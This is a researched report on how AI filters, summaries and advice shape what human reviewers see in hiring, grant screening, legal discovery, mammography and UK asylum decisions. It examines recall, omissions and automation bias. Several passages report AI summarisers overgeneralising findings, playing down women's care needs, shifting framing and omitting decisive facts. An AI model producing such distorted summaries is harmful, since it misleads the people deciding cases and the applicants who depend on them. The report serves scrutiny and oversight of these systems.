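# Human ownership of judgment when AI filters, summarises and frames what reviewers see first

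## How filters and rankings decide which cases a reviewer reads

Research funders, employers and public agencies often receive more applications than their staff can read closely. Some now use an AI system to score or sort all the applications before a reviewer (the person who assesses a case and makes or recommends the decision) opens any. The system's output therefore determines how much human attention each applicant gets, if any.

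### How a threshold sorts the pool

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, mapped a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool follows a common sequence. A rule first removes candidates who don't meet a mandatory requirement. The rest answer questions in a chat interview. Software scores each answer separately and adds up the scores according to a template that the supplier and the employer write together. The tool then ranks the candidates by total score, highest first.

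A ranking becomes a decision about what gets read when someone sets a cutoff, either at a certain score (a threshold) or after a certain number of cases. With one cutoff, reviewers read the cases above it and the institution rejects or shelves the rest. With two, reviewers read the top group closely and the middle group quickly, and nobody opens the bottom group. A ranked list can have much the same effect without a cutoff, because a reviewer who works from the top and runs short of time will skim the last cases or never reach them.

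An institution chooses where to draw the line based on workload and which mistakes it would rather make. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds biomedical research, and its contractors trained three language models on past proposals and their peer-review scores. Each model then placed new proposals in a bottom, middle or top class. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 trial on 546 proposals. All three models put 116 proposals in the bottom class, at least two put 160 there, and at least one put 216 there. The foundation could therefore have set aside 116 proposals or nearly twice as many, depending on how many models had to agree. It required all three to agree so that fewer proposals would be rejected unfairly.

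Reviewers also need to know how each score was produced. In the recruitment tool, most candidates were scored automatically, but the supplier sent a minority to outside human assessors, and the ranked list didn't show which were which. The human assessors considered a candidate's earlier answers when scoring later ones, while the software scored each answer separately, so equal totals could mean different things. After the assessment, the supplier had to disclose which candidates a person had scored.

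### Rejections that no reviewer saw

Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the tool into the municipality's hiring process. They drew up these models before any integration, so the comparison covers where information would flow and who could act on it, and includes no data on how recruiters behaved. One of the researchers co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment.

Before the tool was introduced, recruiters and the hiring manager each graded the CVs on a four-point scale and then met to pick a shortlist. In the lightest of the three arrangements, the tool takes in applications and applies the mandatory requirements, and people still assess everyone who meets them. In the middle one, people still meet to pick the shortlist, but instead of grading candidates beforehand they receive the AI's ranking, with a score for each interview question. The authors expect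 that ranking to anchor the discussion, since accepting it takes no effort and overriding it means going through each candidate's detailed scores. They infer this from how the process is designed and did not measure the effect.

The most automated arrangement drops the meeting. Candidates ranked above a threshold go on to a personality test and an interview, and those below it are rejected without any human step. The paper lists questions that each role in the process should be able to answer, and marks each one as answerable, partly answerable or blocked. For candidates below the threshold, it marks as blocked the recruiter's question of whether the candidate meets the criteria and the hiring manager's question of whether he or she can take responsibility for the decision. Both questions were answerable before the tool was introduced.

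Owning a judgment means being able to explain, endorse, defend and correct it, and having had the authority to decide otherwise. In the most fully automated arrangement, a hiring manager cannot do this for a candidate who scored below the cutoff. She does not know what the candidate said in the interview, had no occasion to disagree with the score, and would be opening the file for the first time if the candidate complained. Her care in interviewing the candidates who reach her does not extend to those who were filtered out.

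Institutions have always rejected some applicants without reading their applications, for example because they missed a closing date or lacked a required licence. An official can explain and check a missed deadline in a minute, but can hardly do the same for a total score that several models produced from free-text answers. When AI does all the filtering, a person can still own the policy, which is the choice of tool, template and cutoff score. That person is the system owner, who is named as answerable for how the institution configures the AI. To defend the policy, the system owner has to know how many good candidates it rejects.

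### Recall and the elusion rate

Two figures measure how many worthy cases a filter misses. Recall is the share of all worthy cases that the filter passed to reviewers. The elusion rate is the share of discarded cases that the filter should have passed. Recall can't be calculated from the reviewers' decisions alone, because reviewers see only the cases that reached them. Someone also has to read discarded cases, though a random sample is enough to estimate recall.

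Suppose 10,000 people apply for a grant. The AI passes 2,000 applications, and reviewers find 400 of those worthy. Nobody has read the other 8,000. The institution draws 300 of them at random, reads them in full and finds 6 worthy ones.

- Elusion rate: 6 ÷ 300 = 2%
- Worthy applications missed: 2% × 8,000 = about 160
- Recall: 400 ÷ (400 + 160) = about 71%

This filter lost about two in every seven worthy applicants, even though its elusion rate was only 2%. Both figures can be true because worthy applications are rare and the discard pile is large. On these numbers, only 5.6% of the whole pool was worthy, so a filter that discarded applications at random would have had an elusion rate of only 5.6%. An institution can therefore make a poor filter look good by reporting its elusion rate without its recall.

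The estimate also rests on only six worthy applications, and another random sample of 300 might have contained three or ten. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 300 runs from about 0.7% to about 4.3%. Across 8,000 set-aside cases, that is roughly 60 to 340 missed applications, which puts recall between 54% (400 ÷ 740) and 87% (400 ÷ 460). The institution is probably losing more than one worthy applicant in ten and could be losing nearly half. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any mistakes reviewers made in judging the 400 and the 6.

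Suppose instead that the 300 had contained no worthy applications. If the true elusion rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 random draws is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. For a sample of any size *n*, the chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below 1%. But 1% of 8,000 is still 80 people, so recall could be as low as 400 ÷ 480, or 83%. To show recall of 95%, the institution would need a clean sample of about 1,100.

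The size of the pile matters too. If the filter had set aside 80,000 applications for the same 400 successes, a clean sample of 300 could still mean 800 missed ones, twice as many as the reviewers found. The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole pile. Sampling only the cases just under the threshold, which may interest reviewers most, gives no information about unusual cases that the model placed at the very bottom.

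### Sampling the discard pile in litigation

American lawyers have been arguing over this arithmetic since the early 2010s. Each side in a large US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, which can mean sifting millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, software learns from the labels and scores the rest, and the lawyers concentrate on those with high scores. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), widely regarded as the first US opinion to do so. The protocol in that case covered about three million emails. After the software's training rounds, the defendant's lawyers were to read a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had discarded, to see how many relevant ones it had missed.

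*In re Biomet* (2013), a federal case in Indiana about hip implants, shows how a low elusion rate can hide a large loss. Biomet had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before it applied the learning software. Its sampling suggested, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the more than 15 million excluded documents were relevant, or roughly 86,000 to 207,000 documents. Biomet estimated that between 1.37% and 2.47% of the whole collection was relevant. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the keyword step lost about two in five relevant documents. The judge still declined to make Biomet start again, because the extra cost was out of proportion to the likely benefit.

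A reader who knows that the software has already rejected a document may be inclined to agree, so checking a sample of rejected documents can make the filter look more accurate than it is. The protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case in Illinois, addressed this by mixing documents from three groups: 500 that human reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from their review. A subject expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The results measured the reviewers' errors as well as the software's.

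Language models have changed how documents are sorted more than how the sorting is checked. A lawyer now describes what counts as relevant, and the model applies that description to each document, without a long round of labelling first. Relativity, a large supplier of review software, offers a validation step in which lawyers label a random sample themselves and the software compares their labels with the model's to compute the elusion rate and recall. The lawyer who certifies the production to the court can then rely on these measurements for documents that nobody on the team opened.

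Missing a grant applicant or an asylum seeker is different from missing an email, which may have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the production and which the lawsuit can proceed without. Checking a sample of discarded cases shows how well the policy works, but it helps only the people in the sample. In the worked example, the institution finds 6 of its roughly 160 lost applicants, and the rest stay discarded.

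### When people check every discard

At the "la Caixa" Foundation, two eligibility reviewers who have served on the programme's selection committees quickly read every proposal its models flag. If either has a reasonable doubt about discarding a proposal, it goes on to peer review with the others. The foundation wants to spare its pool of about 200 peer reviewers the weakest proposals, and the time saved depends on the check being much shorter than a peer review.

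The 2022 trial was an unusually good test of this arrangement because the models and eligibility reviewers worked in parallel with the normal process. All 546 proposals still went through full peer review, so the foundation later knew how each discarded proposal had fared. The eligibility reviewers kept 30 of the 116 proposals that all three models had flagged for discard, but none of the 30 reached the final interview panels. Two proposals that the reviewers had agreed to discard won funding.

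The models had flagged only one of these two winners. The other was among 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed into the pile for the reviewers, who knew this had been done. In live operation it would have gone straight to peer review, as unflagged proposals do. Here, experienced reviewers who expected weak proposals dismissed it after a quick reading, and it later got funding. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, both projects looked very different from what normally succeeds in the programme. The models have no criteria of merit and work by similarity to past proposals and scores, so they are apt to flag unusual work. The human check is supposed to catch this, but in these two cases the reviewers also dismissed unusual projects. Because the programme funds only about one proposal in twenty, one lost winner matters even beside 86 discards.

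When the foundation showed the eligibility reviewers these results, the reviewers objected that knowing about the flag kept them from reading neutrally. The foundation replied that they should rescue a proposal whenever in doubt, because wasting a few hours of peer review is better than losing a good project. It added that hiding the flag would force them to read every proposal in full, which would eliminate the saving. Many of the reviewers doubted that the exercise was worth the trouble. The foundation declined a suggestion to hold a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening, because it feared funding immature work.

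In the first live round, in 2023, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers rescued 35 of those. Rescuing more than a third is decent evidence that the reviewers were exercising judgment and not just confirming a list. But the 63 discarded proposals never went to peer review, so nobody knows whether any of them would have won. The foundation could estimate how often it discards a winner by sending a small random sample of each year's discards to peer review without any label.

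The "la Caixa" Foundation now routinely uses AI to filter proposals before peer review. According to its *Results of the Call* (2026), 78 of the 800 proposals in the 2026 round were eliminated after AI flagged them and two evaluators agreed, one more applicant withdrew after a flag, and the other 721 proposals went to peer review. The foundation does not say how many flagged proposals the evaluators kept in, so outsiders cannot tell how often the evaluators still disagree with the models.

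Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, most of whom work for the foundation or its contractors, said their major concern was the lack of any appeal. They conceded that the eligibility reviewers evaluate proposals only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the flag. The consequences for applicants have since become heavier, or at least more explicit. Under the foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026) rules, a researcher whose proposal fails this check also cannot lead a proposal in the following year's round. Two people did look at each of these proposals and were free to keep it, which is much better than the hiring arrangement with no human step. But they can defend only a quick opinion that a proposal was not ready, and that opinion keeps the applicant from leading a proposal for two rounds.

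The foundation at least filters only proposals at the bottom of the range. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, notes that the decisive choices in competitive funding calls often concern those in the middle, where filtering would be much harder. It also cites a 2026 study by Nagarajappa and colleagues of a national funding programme in India, where automated screening risked excluding promising proposals before any expert saw them.

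### When every case still gets a reader

The strongest evidence that AI triage can improve outcomes comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this routine or to AI-supported screening (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University's account of the trial.

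In early results, radiologists in the AI group did 44% less screen reading and the group's detection rate was 29% higher, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A higher detection rate does not show how many cancers a programme misses, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one.

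The trial randomised 105,934 women, and HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives interval-cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group, or about 82 cases against 93. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than double reading by more than a fixed margin, and it found that it was not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference as a 12% reduction. The arithmetic is correct, but chance could easily produce a gap of eleven cases.

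The evidence on sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is firmer. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.031). It also reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. So the AI-supported routine found a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms. Because the trial compared whole routines, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the triage and how much from the marks on the images.

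MASAI could count its misses over two years of follow-up because an overlooked cancer usually becomes apparent later. The wrongful rejection of a job applicant or grant proposal seldom shows up in any later record, so employers and funders have to check a random sample of discarded cases instead.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every examination in the AI group, and the AI's score decided whether a second radiologist read it too. MASAI therefore supports using a score to decide how many people read a case, but it did not test a threshold below which no one reads the case.

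## What AI summaries omit and how they tilt a case

When a case gets past the filter, the reviewer may first read a summary of it. Some institutions now use a language model to condense the source record, the full original material such as an interview transcript or a medical file. The summary acts as a second filter within the case, because it determines which facts the reviewer sees first and, if she is short of time, which facts she sees at all.

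### False statements, omissions and shifts of emphasis

Suppose a woman claiming asylum tells her interviewer that armed men came to her brother's shop twice. On the second visit they beat him and told him she would be next. She went to the police, who refused to take a statement, and she hid in a neighbour's cellar for three weeks before leaving the country.

A summary of this interview could contain a false statement, for example that the men came only once. It could omit something, such as the police's refusal. Or it could shift the emphasis: "The claimant describes an incident at a relative's shop. She remained in the area for three weeks afterwards." Both sentences are true, but they present a much weaker claim than the one the woman made.

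The reviewer can catch the false statement by comparing the number of visits in the summary with the transcript. But she could verify every sentence in the summary and still not know that the woman had gone to the police, because the summary omits it and only the transcript records it. A sentence-by-sentence check also misses a shift of emphasis, because the distortion comes from the selection and wording as a whole.

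Checking a summary for omissions also takes more work than checking its statements. If a summary makes 20 statements about a 50-page transcript and gives a page number for each, a reviewer can check them with 20 short lookups. To look for omissions, the reviewer has to read all 50 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to reduce.

There are exceptions. If the summary falsely states that the woman never went to the police, a reviewer might have to search the whole transcript to refute it. And some omissions are easy to notice. An experienced reviewer will probably wonder why the summary of a persecution claim doesn't mention the authorities. She is less likely to notice that a detail specific to this person is missing, and such details can matter a great deal when she is deciding whether to believe the story.

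Any summary leaves out most of the record, and an omission is a fault only when the missing fact could have affected the decision. Someone has to judge which facts those are, and when a model writes the summary, it selects facts before the reviewer has seen anything.

### The Home Office pilot

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has built a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation. It condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into short documents for decision-makers. The department has publicly described the technology only as a large language model. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, obtained documents identifying it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

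The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of an AI summary tool in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. For eight weeks in May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. For another eight weeks in September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Staff logged information on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Staff with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts.

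Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested only how people work with vetted summaries. Similar proportions of sampled decisions from both groups passed the department's quality review, but the pilot was small. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' checking time.

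Users mostly liked the tool. In the survey after the first phase, which had 26 responses, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using it. Only 42% (11 people) thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (probably six people) were not fully confident in it. The second survey drew only six responses, and the department left them out of its analysis.

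The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. According to the Home Office, the designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple and could revisit that choice later. Some staff told evaluators in interviews that they had saved very little time because the references were missing.

None of the 11 interviewees felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, or thought that it could, since it didn't replace any stage of the process. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, because people often fail to notice how the first account they read affects how they read the next. Interviews might reveal that someone had openly relied on a summary, but a decision-maker who never registered a fact can't report that its absence affected her.

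### What the time saving implies about reading

Ministers presented the saving as a gain in productivity. On the day the evaluation came out, the asylum minister Angela Eagle told LBC radio that the tool could cut "the amount of time it takes for cases to be summarised" by nearly a third (Byline Times, 2025). But the pilot measured the time decision-makers spent reviewing transcripts, not summarising them.

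A year later her successor, Alex Norris, assured Parliament that decision-makers using the tool must read all the evidence and case notes specific to a claimant before deciding. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces his answer of 28 April 2026.

The two statements can both be true, depending on how long the transcripts are. If 23 minutes is 32% of the usual time, decision-makers took about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and about 49 with it, presumably including some time on the summary. At 250 words a page, a 50-page transcript has 12,500 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 52 minutes to read it once without taking notes or going back, slightly more than the 49 available. A 30-page transcript would take only about 31 minutes. The department did not publish the average length, so the figures do not prove that anyone skipped pages.

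They do suggest that staff spent about a third less time with the transcript. Some may have skimmed, and others may have read faster because they already knew the outline. Others may have read every page once and used the summary in place of a second reading, since the department intended it partly for people returning to a case. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes too far if it means that staff who saved time must have broken the rule, because those who skipped only a second reading would still have read the whole transcript.

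Even so, the more innocent explanations make omissions harder to catch. People who skip a second reading lose a chance to notice what they missed in the first, and people who read quickly with an outline in mind may look mainly for what it contains. Some staff said they had saved little time because the summary lacked references. They were apparently trying to trace its statements back to the transcript. If so, part of the average time saving came from colleagues who did less of this checking.

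A duty to read the evidence is also different from a duty to check the summary against it. Alsherif and Deen (2026) say in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that caseworkers have no obligation to verify the AI's output against the original material. This doesn't contradict the minister, because a decision-maker can read the whole transcript, return to the summary a few days later when she writes her decision, and never compare the two.

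### The 2026 rollout and the checks that followed

A week before the tool went live for asylum caseworkers on 27 April 2026, an MP asked about error rates and Norris gave the pilot's figures, in an answer also carried by Parallel Parliament. But in the pilot, specialists stopped the bad summaries before anyone used them. After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked only a sample, so most summaries reached decision-makers without a specialist's check.

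Illingworth reports the sampling results, which the department disclosed in response to freedom-of-information requests. Specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout; 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that failed or that someone flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The published numbers don't fully add up, because 19 of the 203 neither passed nor failed at first, so up to 64 should have gone to the second review, not 56.

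Open Rights Group used the same sampling in a six-month investigation that also drew on eleven written parliamentary questions and two letters from ministers. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that, by the organisation's reading, 22% of the sample failed at the first stage and 15% at the second, against 9% in the pilot. The 15% is the 30 second-stage failures divided by all 203 summaries.

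If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 28% for first-stage failures and about 11% to 20% for second-stage failures. Both ranges lie above 9%, but this doesn't show that the tool got worse, because the tests were different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, as the Home Office explained in September 2026, a summary failed if specialists found it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or if it scored 2 or below for consistency with the transcript.

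The change in the test matters most for omissions. One of the five criteria on the specialists' form is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview. Specialists score it, but according to Illingworth a low score cannot by itself make a summary fail. Some omissions may count indirectly, because a specialist could still decide that a summary with a large gap was no use for orientation. But a summary that was consistent with the transcript and gave a serviceable outline could pass without the fact on which the claim depended. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of omissions, which are the fault that decision-makers are least able to detect for themselves.

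Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, estimates that the sample covered just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. That percentage rests on an estimate of about 70,000 cases, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The bigger problem is that, as with a filter's discard pile, checking a sample does nothing for the cases outside it. If there were 70,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, about 10,500 people had their claims considered with the help of a bad one.

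There are few other ways to find those errors. Caseworkers can report a faulty summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The department's regular quality assurance checks whether the decision-maker considered all the documents supporting a claim, but does not assess the summary. Claimants can't report errors because the department neither tells them specifically that it has used AI nor shows them the summary. The tool was also missing from the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered summarising tools. The Home Office told Illingworth's sources that development began before registration became mandatory and that it was completing its records retrospectively.

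Open Rights Group has also questioned whether the tool saves time overall. Its analysis of Home Office data, as reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, found that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims can all affect these figures, so they don't show that the summaries slowed decisions. But the 23-minute saving measured in the pilot had not produced a visible gain across the system.

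A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide asylum claims and that the AI tools only "assist in navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The spokesperson added that staff cannot use the tools in isolation, that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance, and that it has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The independent inspector of borders and immigration was then considering whether to investigate.

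The reply answers the charge that a machine decides asylum claims, but critics of the tool have mostly made a different point. Martha Dark, founder of the campaign group Foxglove, told Context in *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* that a human in the loop may be deciding on inaccurate information from a summary. Whether that happens depends on how closely caseworkers read the transcript, and the only evidence the department has published on this so far is caseworkers' own accounts.

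### Experiments on accuracy and framing

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader than the evidence, as when "the treatment worked in this group of patients" turns into "the treatment works". Most of the models overgeneralised, with DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B doing so at rates from 26% to 73%. Asking the models to be accurate did not fix the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

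Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for the models' summaries than for those written by people (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The same tendency could harm asylum claimants, although the study did not test this. A claimant might say, "I think it was in March." If the summary states March as fact and she later says April, the decision-maker may see a contradiction and find her less credible, when the transcript shows only that she was unsure of the date.

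In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics studied shifts of emphasis in AI summaries of social care records. He took the case notes of 617 older people from a London council and created a male and a female version of each person's notes, changing only the gender. Several models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Any consistent difference within the pairs therefore had to come from the model.

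Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. It wrote more about men's physical and mental health, described their needs more directly, and played down women's needs more often. In one pair of summaries written from the same notes, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations and able to maintain her personal care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, so this is a fault of particular models rather than of AI summaries in general.

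A social worker who received only the woman's summary would have no reason to suspect bias. Even if she read the full notes, she might find the summary fair, if slightly optimistic. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many pairs of summaries, which a reviewer handling one case at a time cannot do. The system owner has to test for it before reviewers start relying on the tool.

Summaries can also change the tone of a text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Abeer Alessa and colleagues compared how original texts and the models' summaries were framed, for example as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the models changed the framing in roughly a quarter of cases. Less often, they gave undue weight to the early part of a text, which would be a particular risk with a long interview in which a frightened person describes the worst events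 only near the end.

The same researchers tested whether a changed framing affects people's choices. Participants were more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Buying a product is very different from deciding an asylum claim, and a trained official with a duty to read the file may resist the effect better than a shopper. But the experiment measured what people chose, whereas the Home Office asked people whether they felt influenced.

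AI summaries are sometimes as good as human ones, or better. In *Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization* (2024), Dave Van Veen and colleagues had ten physicians compare models' and medical experts' summaries of texts including radiology reports, patients' questions and doctors' progress notes. The physicians rated the best models' summaries as equivalent to the experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Most such texts are much shorter than an asylum transcript and have a clearer purpose, so there is less to leave out and more agreement on what matters. Still, a fair test of a summarising tool should compare its summaries with tired caseworkers' own notes, not with a perfect summary.

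All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer false statements, but they may not omit less. In an informal test in October 2026, Illingworth put health questions to four chatbots and found that they no longer made errors but still left out information. That was a different task, but if the pattern holds for case summaries, reviewers who check a few statements and find them all correct will come to trust the summaries more and have less reason to look for what is missing.

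### Links to the source

The simplest improvement is to link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. A reviewer who doubts that the men came only once could then click through to the passage instead of searching 50 pages. The Home Office's other asylum tool, which answers questions about conditions in claimants' home countries, gave references in its pilot. Of the survey respondents, 5% lacked confidence in its accuracy, compared with the 23% who were not fully confident in the interview summaries. The surveys covered different tasks and worded the question differently, so the references may not explain the gap.

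Links help only if the reviewer opens them, and a page full of links may look so thorough that nobody clicks. A summary sentence can link to the right passage and still misstate it. Links also can't lead to anything the summary left out.

Software could run the links in the other direction, highlighting every passage in the transcript that the summary drew on. In the invented case, the police's refusal would be unmarked, and a reviewer could read the unmarked passages most closely. But most of any transcript would be unmarked, so she would still have a lot to read. The highlighting also would not reveal a shift of emphasis, since a model can draw on a passage and still play it down.

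### A list of what the summary left out

An institution could also require the model to list what it omitted, but the list would probably leave out facts that the model had misjudged as unimportant when it wrote the summary. A one-page summary of a 50-page transcript leaves out nearly everything, so the model could not list every omission and would have to choose which ones to mention.

A fixed set of questions written by experienced caseworkers and lawyers would work better. They might ask whether the claimant went to the authorities, named any witnesses or explained a delay in leaving. The tool would have to give a page reference for each answer or report that it had found nothing, so an omission would become an explicit statement that the reviewer could check. But the questions would cover only what their writers expected, so they would miss the unusual facts that set one claim apart from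 the others. The grant-screening trial at the "la Caixa" Foundation had a similar weakness with unusual proposals.

The most thorough remedy is to have specialists check every summary before release, as the Home Office did in its pilot. A specialist has to read the transcript to find omissions. If that takes close to the 72 minutes that decision-makers needed without the tool, checking would take far longer than the 23 minutes the tool saves. Full checking makes sense for a trial or for especially serious cases, but doing it for every claim would defeat the tool's purpose of saving time.

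### Correction by the person concerned

The claimant knows what she said in her interview, so if she saw the summary, she would notice at once that it omits the police, without having to read 50 pages. At present, asylum claimants in the UK can correct the records of their interviews but cannot see the AI summaries of them. Alsherif and Deen count this lack of access among the tool's main failures, and a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group also raised it.

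To give her that chance, the department would send her the summary with the transcript, in a language she reads, and allow time for a reply. But a claimant without a lawyer may not know which parts of her story matter in law, and could approve a summary that leaves out her best point. Translation and waiting would also slow down a process that the tool was supposed to speed up. Some people would be too frightened or unwell to reply, and the department should not treat their silence as agreement.

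Claimants would also have an interest in making the summary more favourable, so the department shouldn't simply rewrite it at their request. It could attach their correction, with the page of the transcript that supports it, and leave the decision-maker to resolve any disagreement from the record. She should receive the correction with the summary, so that she doesn't form a view of the case without it.

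## Whether the reviewer or the AI should judge first

Many upstream AI systems give an opinion as well as a summary. They score an application, rate a scan or recommend refusing a claim. An institution can show the reviewer this opinion before she reads the source record, while she reads it, after she has written down her own view, or only as comments on her finished review. The order matters because people find it hard to disregard an opinion once they have seen it.

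Seeing the AI's output first can lead to anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring occurs when the first figure or opinion a person sees pulls her later judgment towards it, and a colleague's remark can cause it as easily as software can. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the output fails to flag.

### How wrong advice affects reviewers

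In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated an average of 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

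Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the same 12 images unaided, and part of the gap may exist because those images were harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The percentages therefore don't carry over directly to practice. A product used in a hospital would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but its users might also trust it more.

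A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. Some of the marks wrongly flagged harmless variations in the blood vessels. Without the AI, inexperienced readers had rated the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the marks, they did so in only 7. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

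Experience protected readers from wrong advice completely in the aneurysm experiment but only partly in the mammography one. An institution can expect senior reviewers to resist wrong advice better than juniors, but it can't rely on seniority alone, especially since the groups in both experiments were small.

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a cancer case was clear. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked less often and for less time, even though the image was in front of them throughout. A reviewer with the full transcript open could likewise pass over a page because the AI had found nothing there.

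These radiology experiments had a correct answer, which hiring often lacks. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Some rounds included recommendations from a simulated AI, which the researchers had set to favour white candidates, favour non-white candidates or treat both alike.

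Without the AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time, whichever group that was. Previous hiring experience made no difference. Under some conditions, the AI influenced even participants who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype for the job.

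The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes the candidates as equally qualified, so participants lost nothing in quality by accepting a recommendation and may have used it to break a tie. Real recruiters might resist more when one candidate is clearly better. But shortlists often come down to close calls, and, as with the gender bias in care summaries, no single case would reveal the discrimination.

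### When AI advice helps

Institutions could hide AI advice if it only did harm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

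The comparison is with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so a combination can improve on the person and still fall short of the AI. The average also combines opposite effects. Adding the AI improved results where people were more accurate, but where the AI was more accurate, adding people made results worse than the AI's own.

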